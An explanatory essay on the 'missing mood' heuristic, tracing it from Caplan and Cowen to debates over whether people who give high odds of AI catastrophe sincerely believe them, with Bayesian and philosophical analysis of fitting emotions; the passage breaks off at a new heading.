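# The "missing mood": why people who call a danger grave often do not act or feel as if it were

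## What "missing mood" means and where the term comes from

A missing mood is the absence of a feeling one would expect a reasonable person with a stated view to have. The economist Bryan Caplan introduced the term in 2016 for political arguments. Other writers have since applied it to people who say that artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy civilization, yet seem neither upset nor moved to act. In both uses, a mismatch between someone's mood and their words is taken as a sign that they may have reasoned badly or may not quite believe what they are saying.

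Elon Musk, whose companies include the maker of the Grok AI models, is a recent example. In March 2025 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% to 20%. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of that estimate in an interview in July 2026. RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»* (2026), a Russian-language account of the interview, reports that she told him he now seemed much calmer. Musk answered that the risk was still not zero, but that he had decided to look on the bright side because nobody could stop the momentum. He added that it would probably be a mistake to press a button that halted AI development, even if one existed. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reports that he also predicted humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. His companies continued to invest heavily in AI.

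He allowed for up to one chance in five of catastrophe, yet showed no distress about it and carried on as before. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that he backed calls to slow AI development in September, so this description fits July better than the autumn. "Missing mood" is a name for what looks odd about this combination. Below, "the gap" refers to the wider mismatch between how grave people say a danger is and how they feel and act about it.

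### Cowen's fallacy and Epstein's sorrow

The term grew out of an argument between Caplan and his colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen. In March 2011 a reader asked Cowen what he thought of Caplan's moral philosophy, which holds that moral truths are objective and that people grasp them by intuition. In Marginal Revolution's *Meta-ethics, realism, and intuitionism* (2011), Cowen agreed with both claims but doubted that they settle very much, because people are not good at detecting ethical truth. He noticed that few people share this combination of views. Those who think ethics is objective are usually confident about the details, and those who are unsure of the details are usually relativists, although neither pairing is logically necessary. Cowen explained this by arguing that people first choose a mood or attitude and then adopt views that match it, which he called the "fallacy of mood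 affiliation."

A follow-up post, Marginal Revolution's *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011), gave four examples. In one, people see that air and water have become cleaner and so dismiss well-grounded accounts of a particular environmental problem, out of an urgent feeling that pessimism needs an answer. In Bet On It's *An Urgent Defense of Optimism*, Caplan wrote that Cowen had him in mind, admitted to the urgent feeling, and said he was having it right then.

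The economist David Henderson later objected to Cowen's wording. He wrote on Econlib in 2019 that people can seldom choose their moods, and that a mood tends to arise from the views a person already has and the facts as that person sees them. The idea of a missing mood depends on this point. An observer can infer something about a person's beliefs from a mood, or the lack of one, if moods follow from beliefs, but learns mostly about temperament if the mood comes first.

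The other source was Alex Epstein, a defender of the fossil fuel industry. In *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, Epstein (2014) wrote that the proper reaction to discovering that fossil fuels pose a major danger "would be sorrow," because the energy that runs civilization would turn out to have a tragic flaw. He considered this sadder news than learning that wireless technology causes brain cancer. He thought people should also be grateful to the fossil fuel companies for what they had done, accept that hard years lay ahead, and commit to the best alternatives, by which he meant hydroelectric and nuclear power. Caplan quoted the passage on Econlib (2014), calling it maybe the best paragraph in the book, and offered to post a cartoon of it if anyone could draw one. He used it more seriously a year later.

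### Caplan's two posts

That use was in *The Meaning of Mood*, which Caplan published in December 2015 on Econlib, an economics site, and which now also appears on his own site, Bet On It. Caplan granted that wanting to feel a certain way can lead people into error, but thought Cowen had left out that some moods are symptoms of accuracy. He thought listeners are right to give more credence to a person who discusses alleged war crimes somberly than to one who is flippant about them. One of his main reasons for never looking into Holocaust denial was that the deniers he had come across found genocide hilarious.

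From Epstein's paragraph Caplan drew a package of four moods that a reasonable opponent of fossil fuels would feel:

1. sadness that a crucial resource has terrible side effects;
2. gratitude for what the resource has made possible;
3. resignation to giving up many of those benefits;
4. determination to save as many of them as possible by using the best substitutes.

Caplan argued that an opponent who shows none of these is probably not reasonable, and that if almost every opponent lacks them, the movement's central tenets deserve suspicion. He reasoned that an appropriate mood suggests that the speaker is credible, and that a credible speaker is more likely to be right. But he called the method a "fallible heuristic" and acknowledged that a missing mood does not show that a view is false. He said that anyone with the time and expertise to examine the claims directly should do that and ignore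 the moods. He cited no psychological research on whether mood and accuracy go together, and ended by asking readers for the best research on the question.

In January 2016 came *The Missing Moods*, in which Caplan tried the heuristic on three positions that he rejects.

Caplan's first example was the hawk. Modern war almost always kills many innocent people, so a reasonable supporter of a war would feel sorrow and keep looking for a peaceful way out. Caplan wrote that he had never known a hawk like this. The ones he knew showed anger and machismo, and when he brought up civilian deaths, they appealed to the enemy's collective guilt and sometimes laughed. As a public example, he cited Senator Ted Cruz's quip about finding out whether sand can glow in the dark.

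Caplan next considered supporters of immigration restrictions. He argued that moving from a poor country to a rich one is an almost foolproof way to escape poverty, because the same worker produces more there. He thought a person who accepted this but still judged the long-run harms of immigration to be greater would feel anguish at the waste, and pity for people whose only fault was having the wrong parents. Caplan had met a couple of restrictionists who said such things privately and had read a few who said them publicly, but mostly he saw anger and xenophobia.

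The expected feeling is less obvious with labor market regulation. Rules that force employers to treat workers better also make workers more expensive to hire, so one would expect some jobs to disappear. A supporter who believes the loss is tiny believes something surprising and ought to sound surprised. Caplan was looking for humility about the size of the gains and wonder that there were any. He gave economists who supported regulation some credit for measuring the job losses at all, but they did not seem struck by the coincidence that a higher price lacked its usual effect just where they hoped it would. This is probably his best example, because the missing surprise is very nearly a piece of reasoning. Surprise would be a sign that the person had noticed how strong a presumption the evidence had to overcome.

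Caplan then turned to his own side. He is a pacifist, and he admitted that many avowed pacifists actively sympathize with the evil regimes they do not want to fight. He is also a libertarian who thinks libertarian policies are great for the truly poor, but he had often heard libertarians sneer at the poor in private. He concluded that outsiders have good reason to distrust pacifists and libertarians, and therefore good reason to doubt what they say. Both cases involve the presence of an ugly mood, which is not quite the same as the absence of a decent one, and Caplan did not distinguish the two. He also changed how much weight he gave the evidence. In December he had presented the missing mood as a fallible heuristic, but when he applied it to hawks in January, he called it "a strong reason to think" their view is false. Readers objected in the comments, including one named Jeff, who said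 that Caplan's own posts in favor of open borders rarely sound anguished.

### From the cost of a policy to the danger itself

Caplan believed that hawks and restrictionists sincerely wanted war and closed borders, but that they had not felt the harm these would do and so had probably not weighed it. We can call this the *reliability use* of the term, in which a missing mood is a sign that someone has reasoned carelessly or with bias.

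Soon after the December post appeared on Econlib, a reader, M Larsen, disputed in the comments the premise that calm people are always more believable. Larsen would take someone less seriously if they calmly said that the house was on fire. People have known about the dangers of fossil fuels for decades, Larsen added, so outrage, frustration and possibly even hysteria might by now be as valid as determination. The feelings Caplan asked for were mostly about giving up fossil fuels to reduce the danger, while Larsen's were about the danger itself.

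The AI version of the missing mood uses Caplan's phrase but follows Larsen's reasoning. In *Musk's non-missing mood*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who worked on AI policy grants, described machine learning researchers who gave substantial odds that AI would destroy civilization within a few decades but did not seem very upset about it. He said they lacked a mood they would predictably show if they "really thought" such a future was plausible. By "really thought", he treats a missing mood as a sign that someone does not fully believe what they say, which is the *sincerity use* of the term.

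The two uses can even lead to opposite judgments of the same behavior. Caplan considers a calm speaker more reliable than a hysterical one, but when the topic is the end of civilization, calm makes people suspicious. The remedies also differ. A hawk who lacks sorrow should go back and count the deaths the war would cause, and may still favor the war afterwards. A researcher who says the chance of such a catastrophe is 15% but does not mean it should either revise the number or start living as if it were true.

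Muehlhauser gave Elon Musk as his example of someone whose mood was *not* missing. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about AI, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and looked dejected. He said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and had warned Congress, President Obama and a meeting of all 50 governors, but nobody had listened. Muehlhauser concluded that Musk felt the danger deeply and was spending a significant share of his time and money on it. Musk already thought his efforts were futile in that interview. In 2026 he thought AI was unstoppable but was cheerful, though his stated odds had been roughly unchanged since at least March 2025. Judging his sincerity by his expression would therefore give different answers on the two occasions.

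Journalists now raise the sincerity question without using the term "missing mood". In September 2026 the Irish Times asked why anyone should pay into a pension if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, and it interviewed Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, about this. Véliz thought there was a real question whether people believe what they say, and suggested that for some of them the forecasts might be partly a marketing strategy. That would be ordinary insincerity, but the sincerity use of "missing mood" also covers people who report a probability honestly but have never let it sink in.

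A much less accusatory version of Caplan's idea circulates on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. *On missing moods and tradeoffs* applies the phrase to anyone, oneself included, who accepts a tradeoff without feeling sad about what is lost. It may be right to keep some events selective, but turning people away is still sad, and an organizer who feels nothing may have stopped keeping track of the loss. The same goes for someone who works on preparing civilization for disasters and feels no regret about people who need help today. One commenter worried that invoking a missing mood can amount to demanding that other people be sad to make the speaker feel better, and thought it was also good to feel good about having made the right decision.

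### What the stated number refers to

Two more terms are common in discussions of AI. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The phrase started partly as a joke, but people now quote such figures on the evening news. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10% (CBS News, 2026).

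Nobody calculated these numbers the way an insurer calculates risk. Alexey Lukatsky, a security consultant whom RTVI asked about Musk's estimate, pointed out that there is no record of 100 earlier civilizations that built advanced AI, 17 of which died. The figures are expert guesses, often about different events. The Irish Times cited nine forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. It also cited a study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts, which gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century, and less than a fifth of that, 0.38%, for extinction.

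The mood to expect from someone depends on how likely they think the danger is, and how soon. Spread evenly, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year. A 0.38% chance by the end of the century, spread the same way, is about 200 times smaller per year. It would be strange to expect the same mood from people holding those two views. Some people decline to give a figure at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview reported in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice," when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

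### Feeling, display and action

Muehlhauser's complaint about the researchers conflated several things. They did not *seem* upset, so he inferred that they were not, and they did not seem to be doing anything in particular as a result. A person can lack the feeling, its outward display or the expected action without lacking the other two.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate." When the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, repeated this back to him, he said "Yes," and she said "Wow… oh my God," according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hinton fails the test if we judge only by the emotion he showed. But a one-word answer on television is poor evidence of what he feels, and he has acted on the danger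 by repeatedly warning the public about AI since he left Google in 2023.

People may also have reasons to hide a feeling. Joseph Hertzlinger, a reader of Caplan's second post on Econlib, suggested that hawks pretend to have no sympathy for enemy civilians because an enemy who sees sympathy will exploit it. If that is right, Caplan mistook hidden sympathy for a lack of sympathy.

We can call a mood missing only when a person has stated a view that calls for it. *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026) puts the puzzle in everyday language. Serious people warn of a one-in-ten chance of destruction, yet as Craig Oliver travels around London he sees people reading books. Oliver says he has little choice but to believe the experts, so it is fair to ask about his own mood. We can't say the same mood is missing in the people reading, because they haven't said what they think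 the odds are.

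## What a missing mood is evidence of

Drawing a conclusion from a missing mood takes four steps:

1. The stated view. A machine learning researcher says there is a 15% chance that AI will destroy civilization within a few decades.
2. The expected mood. An observer asks how a reasonable person with that view would feel, and decides that they would be distressed.
3. The observed mood. The researcher seems cheerful.
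4. The conclusion. The observer infers that the researcher does not fully believe the number, or arrived at it carelessly.

Readers objected to all four steps within days of Caplan's December 2015 post on Econlib. ThomasH thought Caplan had misdescribed the stated view. He said the people Caplan called opponents of fossil fuels really oppose the harm that carbon dioxide does, and want to reduce it cheaply. He added that they are deciding about future emissions, so gratitude for past ones is irrelevant. Dan Miller disputed the observed mood, because he thought sadness, resignation and determination were quite common among environmentalists. Ryan Miller disputed the conclusion. He argued that people who already distrusted fossil fuel companies over pollution and injured workers would not be shocked to learn about climate change, so their mood mostly reflected their earlier outlook. Hazel Meade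 replied that this outlook was itself a reason to suspect bias. Ryan Miller answered that there was by then plenty of evidence about the climate, so there was no need to judge the question by how activists reacted.

A reader called mk objected that you need a very good theory of how minds work to predict which mixture of feelings a belief should produce, and that nobody had shown Caplan's was good enough. If you asked 100 random people to name the most plausible mixture, they probably wouldn't agree. This is a serious problem for Caplan's combination of four moods, but less of one for the AI version, where the observer expects only some sign of distress.

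### How much the absence of distress should change one's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The size of the revision depends on how much more common the evidence is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Suppose an observer thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 90% of insincere speakers show no distress, and that only 10% of sincere speakers show none. (All of these numbers are invented.) Then:

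P(insincere | no distress) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Suppose there are 100 insincere speakers and 100 sincere ones. If 90 of the insincere speakers and 10 of the sincere ones show no distress, 90% of the undistressed people are insincere. But if 60 of the sincere speakers also show no distress, there are 150 undistressed people, and only 60% of them are insincere. In that case, seeing no distress raises an observer's estimate that a speaker is insincere only from 50% to 60%.

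The starting point also matters. In the table below, the assumed share of insincere speakers who show no distress stays at 90%, and the other two numbers vary.

| Sincere speakers who show no distress | Probability of insincerity, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |

Most of the disagreement about missing moods is therefore about how often sincere people look calm. Muehlhauser claims that the researchers would predictably be upset if they really believed their numbers, which implies that sincere people rarely look calm. There are ordinary reasons to think they often do, since feelings fade over the years and people keep their composure at work.

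Seeing more calm people does not necessarily strengthen the evidence that they are insincere. If 90% of insincere speakers and 60% of sincere ones show no distress, each calm speaker multiplies the odds of insincerity by 1.5. An observer who meets ten calm researchers might apply that factor ten times and conclude that the odds are about 58 times higher that people in the field don't mean what they say. That would be right only if each researcher's calm were independent of the others'. If they all picked up the same professional manner, the tenth calm researcher adds almost no evidence beyond the first nine.

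The same calculation applies to conduct. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described AI companies warning of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Critics see this as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. A company whose warnings were marketing would certainly keep building, but continued building is strong evidence of insincerity only if a company that believed its warnings would probably stop. Axios also noted that the big labs work with new models weeks before their release and have early data on later models months in advance. Their staff may be worried about things the critics haven't seen, which is a reason to start from a lower probability of insincerity.

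A missing mood may show that a speaker is unreliable, but counting it against the speaker's view requires a further inference, which Caplan drew in Bet On It. But suppose a hawk has reasoned so carelessly that their support for a war is worthless as evidence. A listener should then return to their earlier opinion of the war, and has no reason yet to think the war *less* justified than they did before the hawk spoke.

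To reach that further conclusion, Caplan needs a claim about hawks as a group. If the war were justified, some thoughtful people would have supported it with sorrow, and he would probably have come across them. Their absence would then count against the war. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a fair sample of hawks, and Caplan drew his from people he knew and people in public life, where a politician's joke about bombing spreads much further than a somber speech.

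### Different values and disputed premises

A person can lack the expected mood because they have different values. A hawk who cares a great deal about fellow citizens and very little about foreigners might count the civilian deaths correctly and feel no sorrow about them. Caplan's test implies that this hawk has probably reasoned badly, but the reasoning may be flawless given what the hawk cares about. Such people raise the share of careful reasoners who fail the test, which makes failing it weaker evidence of bad reasoning.

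One commenter on *On missing moods and tradeoffs* likes the concept but noticed, while using it, that telling someone they lack a mood can assume that you both share the same values. The commenter wanted to do more work first to establish that the values were shared.

Caplan could reply that learning about a speaker's values is useful. A listener who cares about foreigners does have good reason to discount this hawk's advice about whether to go to war, but that is no reason to doubt the hawk's claims about the enemy's weapons or the likely number of deaths.

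Differences in values explain less in the case of AI. Almost everyone would prefer that they and their families not die, so a researcher who predicts human extinction can't easily attribute their calm to unusual values, unless they would welcome machines as humanity's successors.

Someone who expects a particular mood may also be assuming the point in dispute. Another commenter on the same post asked why restrictionists should feel anguish about closed borders if they never believed that open borders would enrich mankind and end poverty. Restrictionists have reason to mourn a great loss only if they accept Caplan's economic case for immigration.

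Caplan's example of labor regulation has the same weakness. Some economists think that employers can often hold wages below the competitive level. They expect a modest minimum wage to eliminate few jobs, so they have no reason to sound surprised when a study finds this. Caplan started from his own theory of the labor market and criticized economists for not being surprised by results that contradict it. In his defense, most economists presume that raising the price of something reduces the demand for it, so anyone who rejects this owes an explanation. But sounding surprised would not provide that explanation, so we should ask for it directly.

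The sincerity use does better here because the speaker supplies the premise. An observer who expects distress from a researcher who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe is relying on the researcher's own number. Observers can still add premises of their own, such as the assumption that a person who has accepted a tradeoff should keep feeling bad about it. The commenter who raised the point about open borders doubted this too, writing that people in effective altruism had learned not to agonize over every choice between spending money on themselves and giving it away. In the commenter's view, they do better to choose a budget they feel good about once and then stop thinking about it. Someone who has decided how much of their life to spend on AI risk in the same way might look untroubled and still be sincere.

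### The dispute over an AI pause

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easily an observer can get the expected mood wrong. Belrose argued against a government moratorium on AI research. She thought a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, then the leading model, and push other work into countries with looser rules. Chips would keep improving in the meantime. If their price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and could leap ahead once the pause ended. She also thought alignment research was going pretty well.

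One commenter found Belrose's reasons for skepticism plausible but detected a missing mood. Belrose did not seem to share the commenter's conflicted feelings, and she did not look for other ways to buy time. The commenter would have been reassured to hear that she favored some other restraints, such as labs not publishing their research on AI capabilities, or regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities.

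Another commenter defended her, saying that people had begun to stretch the concept too far. The commenter argued that someone who thinks AI development is on course to be safe, and that a pause could change that, should be happy that disaster will probably not happen and fervently want to talk people out of the pause, and that this was the mood of the essay. The commenter worried that this kind of criticism could pressure people into taking one side.

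When pressed to say what was missing, the critic said Belrose showed no sympathy for the people who wanted a pause and no sense of irony that such a natural safety idea would do harm. The critic then conceded that "missing mood" might not be quite the right concept. The defender answered that the concept is meant to detect motivated reasoning. If someone reports with unrestrained glee that Lithuanians are genetically bad at chess, you can rightly suspect that they already disliked Lithuanians. But the defender argued that Belrose thought of a pause as something like a bomb and had no reason to sympathize with the people who wanted to throw it.

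The defender seems to have been right. The critic had based the expected mood on the critic's own belief that giving up extra time was a real loss. Belrose saw the risks differently. In the comments, she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1% to 2%, and the chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30% to 40%. Given those estimates, it makes sense to fear the pause more, and she wrote in the essay that imagining one made her more afraid than imagining a future without one.

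The critic also made a better argument, which had nothing to do with mood. If alignment is easy, a pause has smaller benefits, but it also does less harm to alignment research, so optimism about alignment does not by itself show that a pause is bad. The critic also listed specific policies, and learned more about Belrose's position from her direct answer than from her tone. She supported regulation based on dangerous capabilities and a proposal for legal liability, was open to slowing down other countries, and partly disagreed about keeping research and models unpublished.

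### Testing opponents and testing oneself

People usually apply the idea to someone on the other side of a debate, as the critic did. Even when Caplan turned to his own side, he found the ugly moods in other pacifists and other libertarians. An observer who checks only opponents will find evidence only against opponents, even if every observation is accurate. The observer is also more likely to misjudge what an opponent should feel, because that requires seeing the issue from a point of view the observer does not share.

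One proposed fix is to start with a specific doubt about an argument and only then look for a missing mood to help locate the flaw. A reader might feel that something is off in an economist's case for a higher minimum wage, notice that the economist never sounds surprised by how few jobs it eliminates, and go back to check how the economist chose the studies. The reader then judges the case by the studies. This prevents anyone from dismissing a view because of a missing mood alone, but it does not remove the bias toward testing opponents, since people have more doubts about arguments they dislike.

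Another way to improve the test is to apply it to yourself. *On missing moods and tradeoffs* describes its author's frequent wish for organizations to be more transparent. When simply rallying for transparency, the author lacks the sense that it has downsides and may prevent good things from happening. Thinking about those downsides has sometimes changed the author's mind entirely. Testing yourself avoids most of the problems above, because you know your own values and premises better than an observer does, and you can notice your feelings directly, while an observer has to guess at them from your face.

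The same post advises caution in testing other people, because spelling out a regret can look defensive between people who trust each other. If the author had to miss their mother's birthday and stressed to their brother how much they cared about her, he would only wonder why they were belaboring the point. AI researchers talking among themselves may leave their distress unspoken for the same reason.

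### The mellow heuristic

In April 2015, eight months before he wrote about moods that signal accuracy, Caplan proposed a simpler rule on Econlib, which he called the mellow heuristic. Under this rule, someone with little direct information about a dispute assumes that the less emotional side is right. He proposed it in response to a talk at Oberlin College by Christina Hoff Sommers, a feminist who disputes many common feminist claims. Students booed and interrupted her, and some sat in the front row with tape over their mouths.

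Caplan gave two reasons for the rule. The first is that emotion drowns out clear thinking. The second is that people who want to persuade others lead with their strongest evidence, so those who mostly emote probably have nothing better. He admitted that the rule would favor Hannibal Lecter in a debate with one of his traumatized victims.

Caplan's readers thought that calm often depends on a speaker's situation. Daniel Kuehn pointed out that a professional speaker will nearly always be calmer than an audience of students, and that people restrain themselves when they know their view is unpopular. Massimo argued nearly the opposite, that people are calmer when they hold power, and said that Nelson Mandela became calmer once he had it. Both may be right about different settings. Jameson distinguished finding the truth from defending it, and thought that defending it sometimes calls for high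 emotion. Jim Glass, a lawyer, partly agreed with Caplan. He had learned early in his career to stay calm when the facts were on his side and to act outraged when they were not. But this also means that skilled speakers choose their emotions for effect.

The mellow heuristic is about how much emotion a person shows, while the missing mood test is about whether the emotion fits the view. Caplan's angry hawks fail both. The two rules conflict when a view calls for strong feeling. A reader named Richard noted that some Holocaust deniers are calm, while the people who protest against them are often very emotional. The mellow heuristic favors the deniers, even though one would expect people who know what happened to be emotional.

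The two rules conflict most sharply over warnings about the end of the world. Someone who warns about AI in visible terror fails the mellow heuristic, and someone who gives the same warning calmly has a missing mood. An observer who picks whichever rule is convenient can dismiss any such warning.

Under Bayes' rule, calm and distress cannot both count against a warning. In the example where 60% of sincere speakers show no distress, seeing no distress raises the probability of insincerity from 50% to 60%. But 40 of the 100 sincere speakers and 10 of the 100 insincere ones do show distress, so seeing it must lower that probability to 20%. Likewise, if a calm warning makes the danger less likely to be real, a distressed warning must make it more likely. An observer can consistently think that a frightened person is more sincere than a calm one but less careful, because those are different conclusions.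 Sincerity matters most for judging whether 15% is someone's real estimate, and care matters more for judging whether the estimate is any good.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay addressed to people who worry about AI, raises a doubt like the one behind the mellow heuristic. It grants that the problem is real, but asks whether people with a strong feeling of doom are perceiving it objectively. They may be expressing some older, personal hurt through it and exaggerating for effect. The essay acknowledges that people for whom this isn't true might find that hard to prove. This is a weakness in the argument, because the same suspicion could fall on someone whose fear was entirely justified.

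### Research on mood and accuracy

When Caplan asked for research on mood and accuracy, a reader named Paul suggested depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see some things more accurately than others do. Paul also noted in the comments on Econlib that depressed people judge that they have no control both when they have none and when they have some. They are biased in a different direction from other people, which sometimes makes them right.

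Later research on fake news supports the mellow heuristic more directly. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, measured the emotions of 409 people and then asked them to judge news headlines. People who felt more emotional beforehand were more likely to believe the fake headlines, but no more likely to believe the real ones. This held across a wide range of emotions.

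A correlation like this could arise because some people are both emotional and gullible, so the researchers also ran four experiments. According to *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of the field, the researchers randomly assigned 3,884 people to rely on emotion, rely on reason, or receive no such instruction, and showed them true and false headlines formatted as Facebook posts. People in the emotion group believed more of the false headlines and were worse at telling true from false, whether or not a headline suited their politics.

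This is good evidence that relying on emotion makes people worse at judging unfamiliar claims, but much weaker evidence about missing moods. In the 409-person study, people reported their feelings before they saw any headlines, so those feelings were not responses to what they read. Caplan's test concerns the feelings that a belief produces. Someone who becomes frightened by studying a danger may differ a great deal from someone who was already frightened when asked to judge a headline.

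Some research suggests that the kind of emotion matters. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of 87 articles, reports that happy moods generally go with believing false information and sad moods with doubting it. Angry people rely more on superficial cues and are less willing to consider opposing views, while anxious people are more willing. If so, Caplan was right to prefer a sorrowful hawk to an angry one, and a worried AI researcher may be a better guide than a cheerful one. But the survey credits these differences to Martel and colleagues, whose 409-person study found that positive and negative emotions had the same effect. Sadness may also have the same drawback as depression, because someone who doubts everything will reject true headlines along with false ones.

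How confident people sound may be a better guide to their forecasting skill than how they feel. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the written explanations of the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in a group. A computer model labeled each sentence as certain or uncertain, and the best forecasters wrote significantly more of the uncertain ones. They also cited outside sources more often and wrote more about past events, while the worst forecasters wrote more about the present and the future.

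Being uncertain differs from giving up. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, started from the hypothesis that guessing and "wallowing in uncertainty" go with less accurate forecasts, because they show resignation or a lack of effort at analysis. On this view, a researcher who says "somewhere between 5% and 20%, and here is why" deserves more trust than one who says that nobody can know, even if both look equally calm. Researchers could check the tournament forecasts against what happened. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 offer no such check, so skill on ordinary questions is at best indirect evidence of skill on that one.

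## Which feelings a grave risk calls for

To call a mood missing, an observer must first decide which mood a reasonable person would have. Caplan did this by imagining a reasonable opponent of fossil fuels, and Muehlhauser by predicting how researchers would feel if they meant what they said. Neither explained what makes one feeling more reasonable than another. Philosophers of emotion have worked on that question and found that "reasonable" can mean several different things.

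### Fitting, useful and decent feelings

Oded Na'aman's *The Rationality of Emotional Change* gives three versions of a case in which you are walking down a dark alley at night and see what looks like the shadow of a large animal. In one, the lights of a passing car have stretched the shadow of a mouse, and your fear is a mistake. In another, the shadow is a bear's, but the bear wanders off, and your fear can pass once it has gone. In the third, the bear stops and looks straight at you. It is more likely to leave you alone if you keep still, but your fear is making you tremble.

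Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear of a bear that is staring at you is fitting because the bear is dangerous, even though the fear might get you killed. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson drew this distinction between fit and usefulness in 2000, and Na'aman explains that they had two kinds of misfit in mind. Regret over spilled milk has the wrong shape if the milk is still in the bottle, and the wrong size if the milk did spill and you weep over it.

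Whether a feeling is morally good to have is also a separate question from whether it fits. A cruel joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, and still be wrong to laugh at. D'Arms and Jacobson call confusing the two questions the "moralistic fallacy." As the philosopher Yao summarizes their warning, we should be suspicious of anyone who argues directly that a feeling is inaccurate because it is immoral.

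A charge of missing mood can rest on any of these standards. Suppose a researcher cheerfully says there is a 15% chance that AI will destroy civilization. One critic thinks cheerfulness doesn't fit such a frightening danger. Another thinks a frightened researcher would work harder. A third thinks it is indecent to be jolly about the possible deaths of billions of people. All three might say that the researcher ought to be more upset, but only the first, who appeals to fit, is addressing whether the researcher has grasped the danger, because a person can fully believe a forecast and still be lazy or tactless.

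Caplan's hawks who laughed about civilian deaths failed in decency at least as much as in accuracy. Their laughter would have been ugly even if the war was justified. People easily move from "nobody should laugh about that" to "he can't have thought about it properly," which is close to the fallacy that D'Arms and Jacobson described.

Even a clear mismatch between someone's feelings and the danger they describe is evidence of disbelief only if people usually feel what fits their beliefs. People can have good reasons not to feel what fits. In *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, Dan Moller (2025) gives the example of mortal combat. Panic may well be fitting, but it would be rational to take a pill that blocked it and let you fight better. Someone who saw a soldier take the pill would not conclude from his calm that he doubted the enemy was armed. Julius Schönherr, in *Two problems of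 fitting grief*, adds that people almost always have a reason of this sort to avoid negative emotions, because these are unpleasant. We should therefore expect people to feel less fear and grief than their beliefs warrant, whatever the beliefs are about.

### How much fear fits a 10% risk

If fear can be the wrong size, there ought to be a right size. The obvious proposal is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, as an insurer would. With about eight billion people alive, the sums look like this:

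- A 10% risk of your own death: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths.
- A 10% risk of human extinction: 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million expected deaths.

Under this proposal, the risk of extinction calls for eight billion times as much fear as the risk to your own life, which is more than anyone can feel. The figure would be even higher if it included people who would have been born later.

Moller accepts that our emotions fall short in this way. He writes that ten thousand deaths are far worse than ten, but we don't feel 1,000 times worse when we hear of them. He compares the emotions to a camera, which cannot capture both pure black and the brightness of the sun. He thinks it would be silly to try to justify this shortfall by claiming that each further death matters less. If he is right, everyone who believes in a serious risk of extinction lacks nearly all of the fear that fits it, even those who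 look terrified, so the shortfall can't be used to tell who is sincere.

The alternative is to deny that fitting emotions follow the multiplication. Krister Bykvist, quoted in Berislav Marušić's *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018), argues that how strongly we should feel about something depends on our personal, temporal or "modal" distance from it. Modal distance is roughly how far a mere possibility is from being actual. Marušić grieved intensely when his mother died, while the deaths of many other mothers leave him cold, and he thinks that is how it should be. If personal distance matters, a parent can rightly fear more for their own child than for a thousand strangers. Modal distance gives us a reason to fear an unlikely catastrophe less than a probable one, but it doesn't determine how much less.

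We can compare the two 10% risks without settling this. Because human extinction would kill everyone, someone who puts the chance of it at 10% within ten years believes that they and their children each have at least a 10% chance of dying in that time. Most people would be shaken if a doctor gave them the same odds. Extinction includes everything that makes the doctor's news frightening, and adds the deaths of everyone they love and the end of everything they hoped would outlast them, so it should call for at least as much fear.

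This argument is good, but it shows less than it seems to about how distressed a person should look. In the United States, a man of 55 has roughly a 10% chance of dying before 65, and most men of 55 are in reasonable spirits. People ordinarily live with a personal risk of this size without showing distress. The doctor's news is upsetting partly because it is new, and a researcher who has believed in the same 10% risk for eight years has had no such news. Moller suggests that happiness and sadness depend more on whether things are getting better or worse than on how good or bad they are.

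The risk to other people is harder to dismiss. A six-year-old's ordinary chance of dying within ten years is tiny, and a parent who calmly accepted their own 10% risk would hardly accept the same risk for the child. Asking forecasters what their estimate means for their own children would reveal more about whether they have absorbed it than watching their faces while they discuss humanity.

### Fear and the hope of escape

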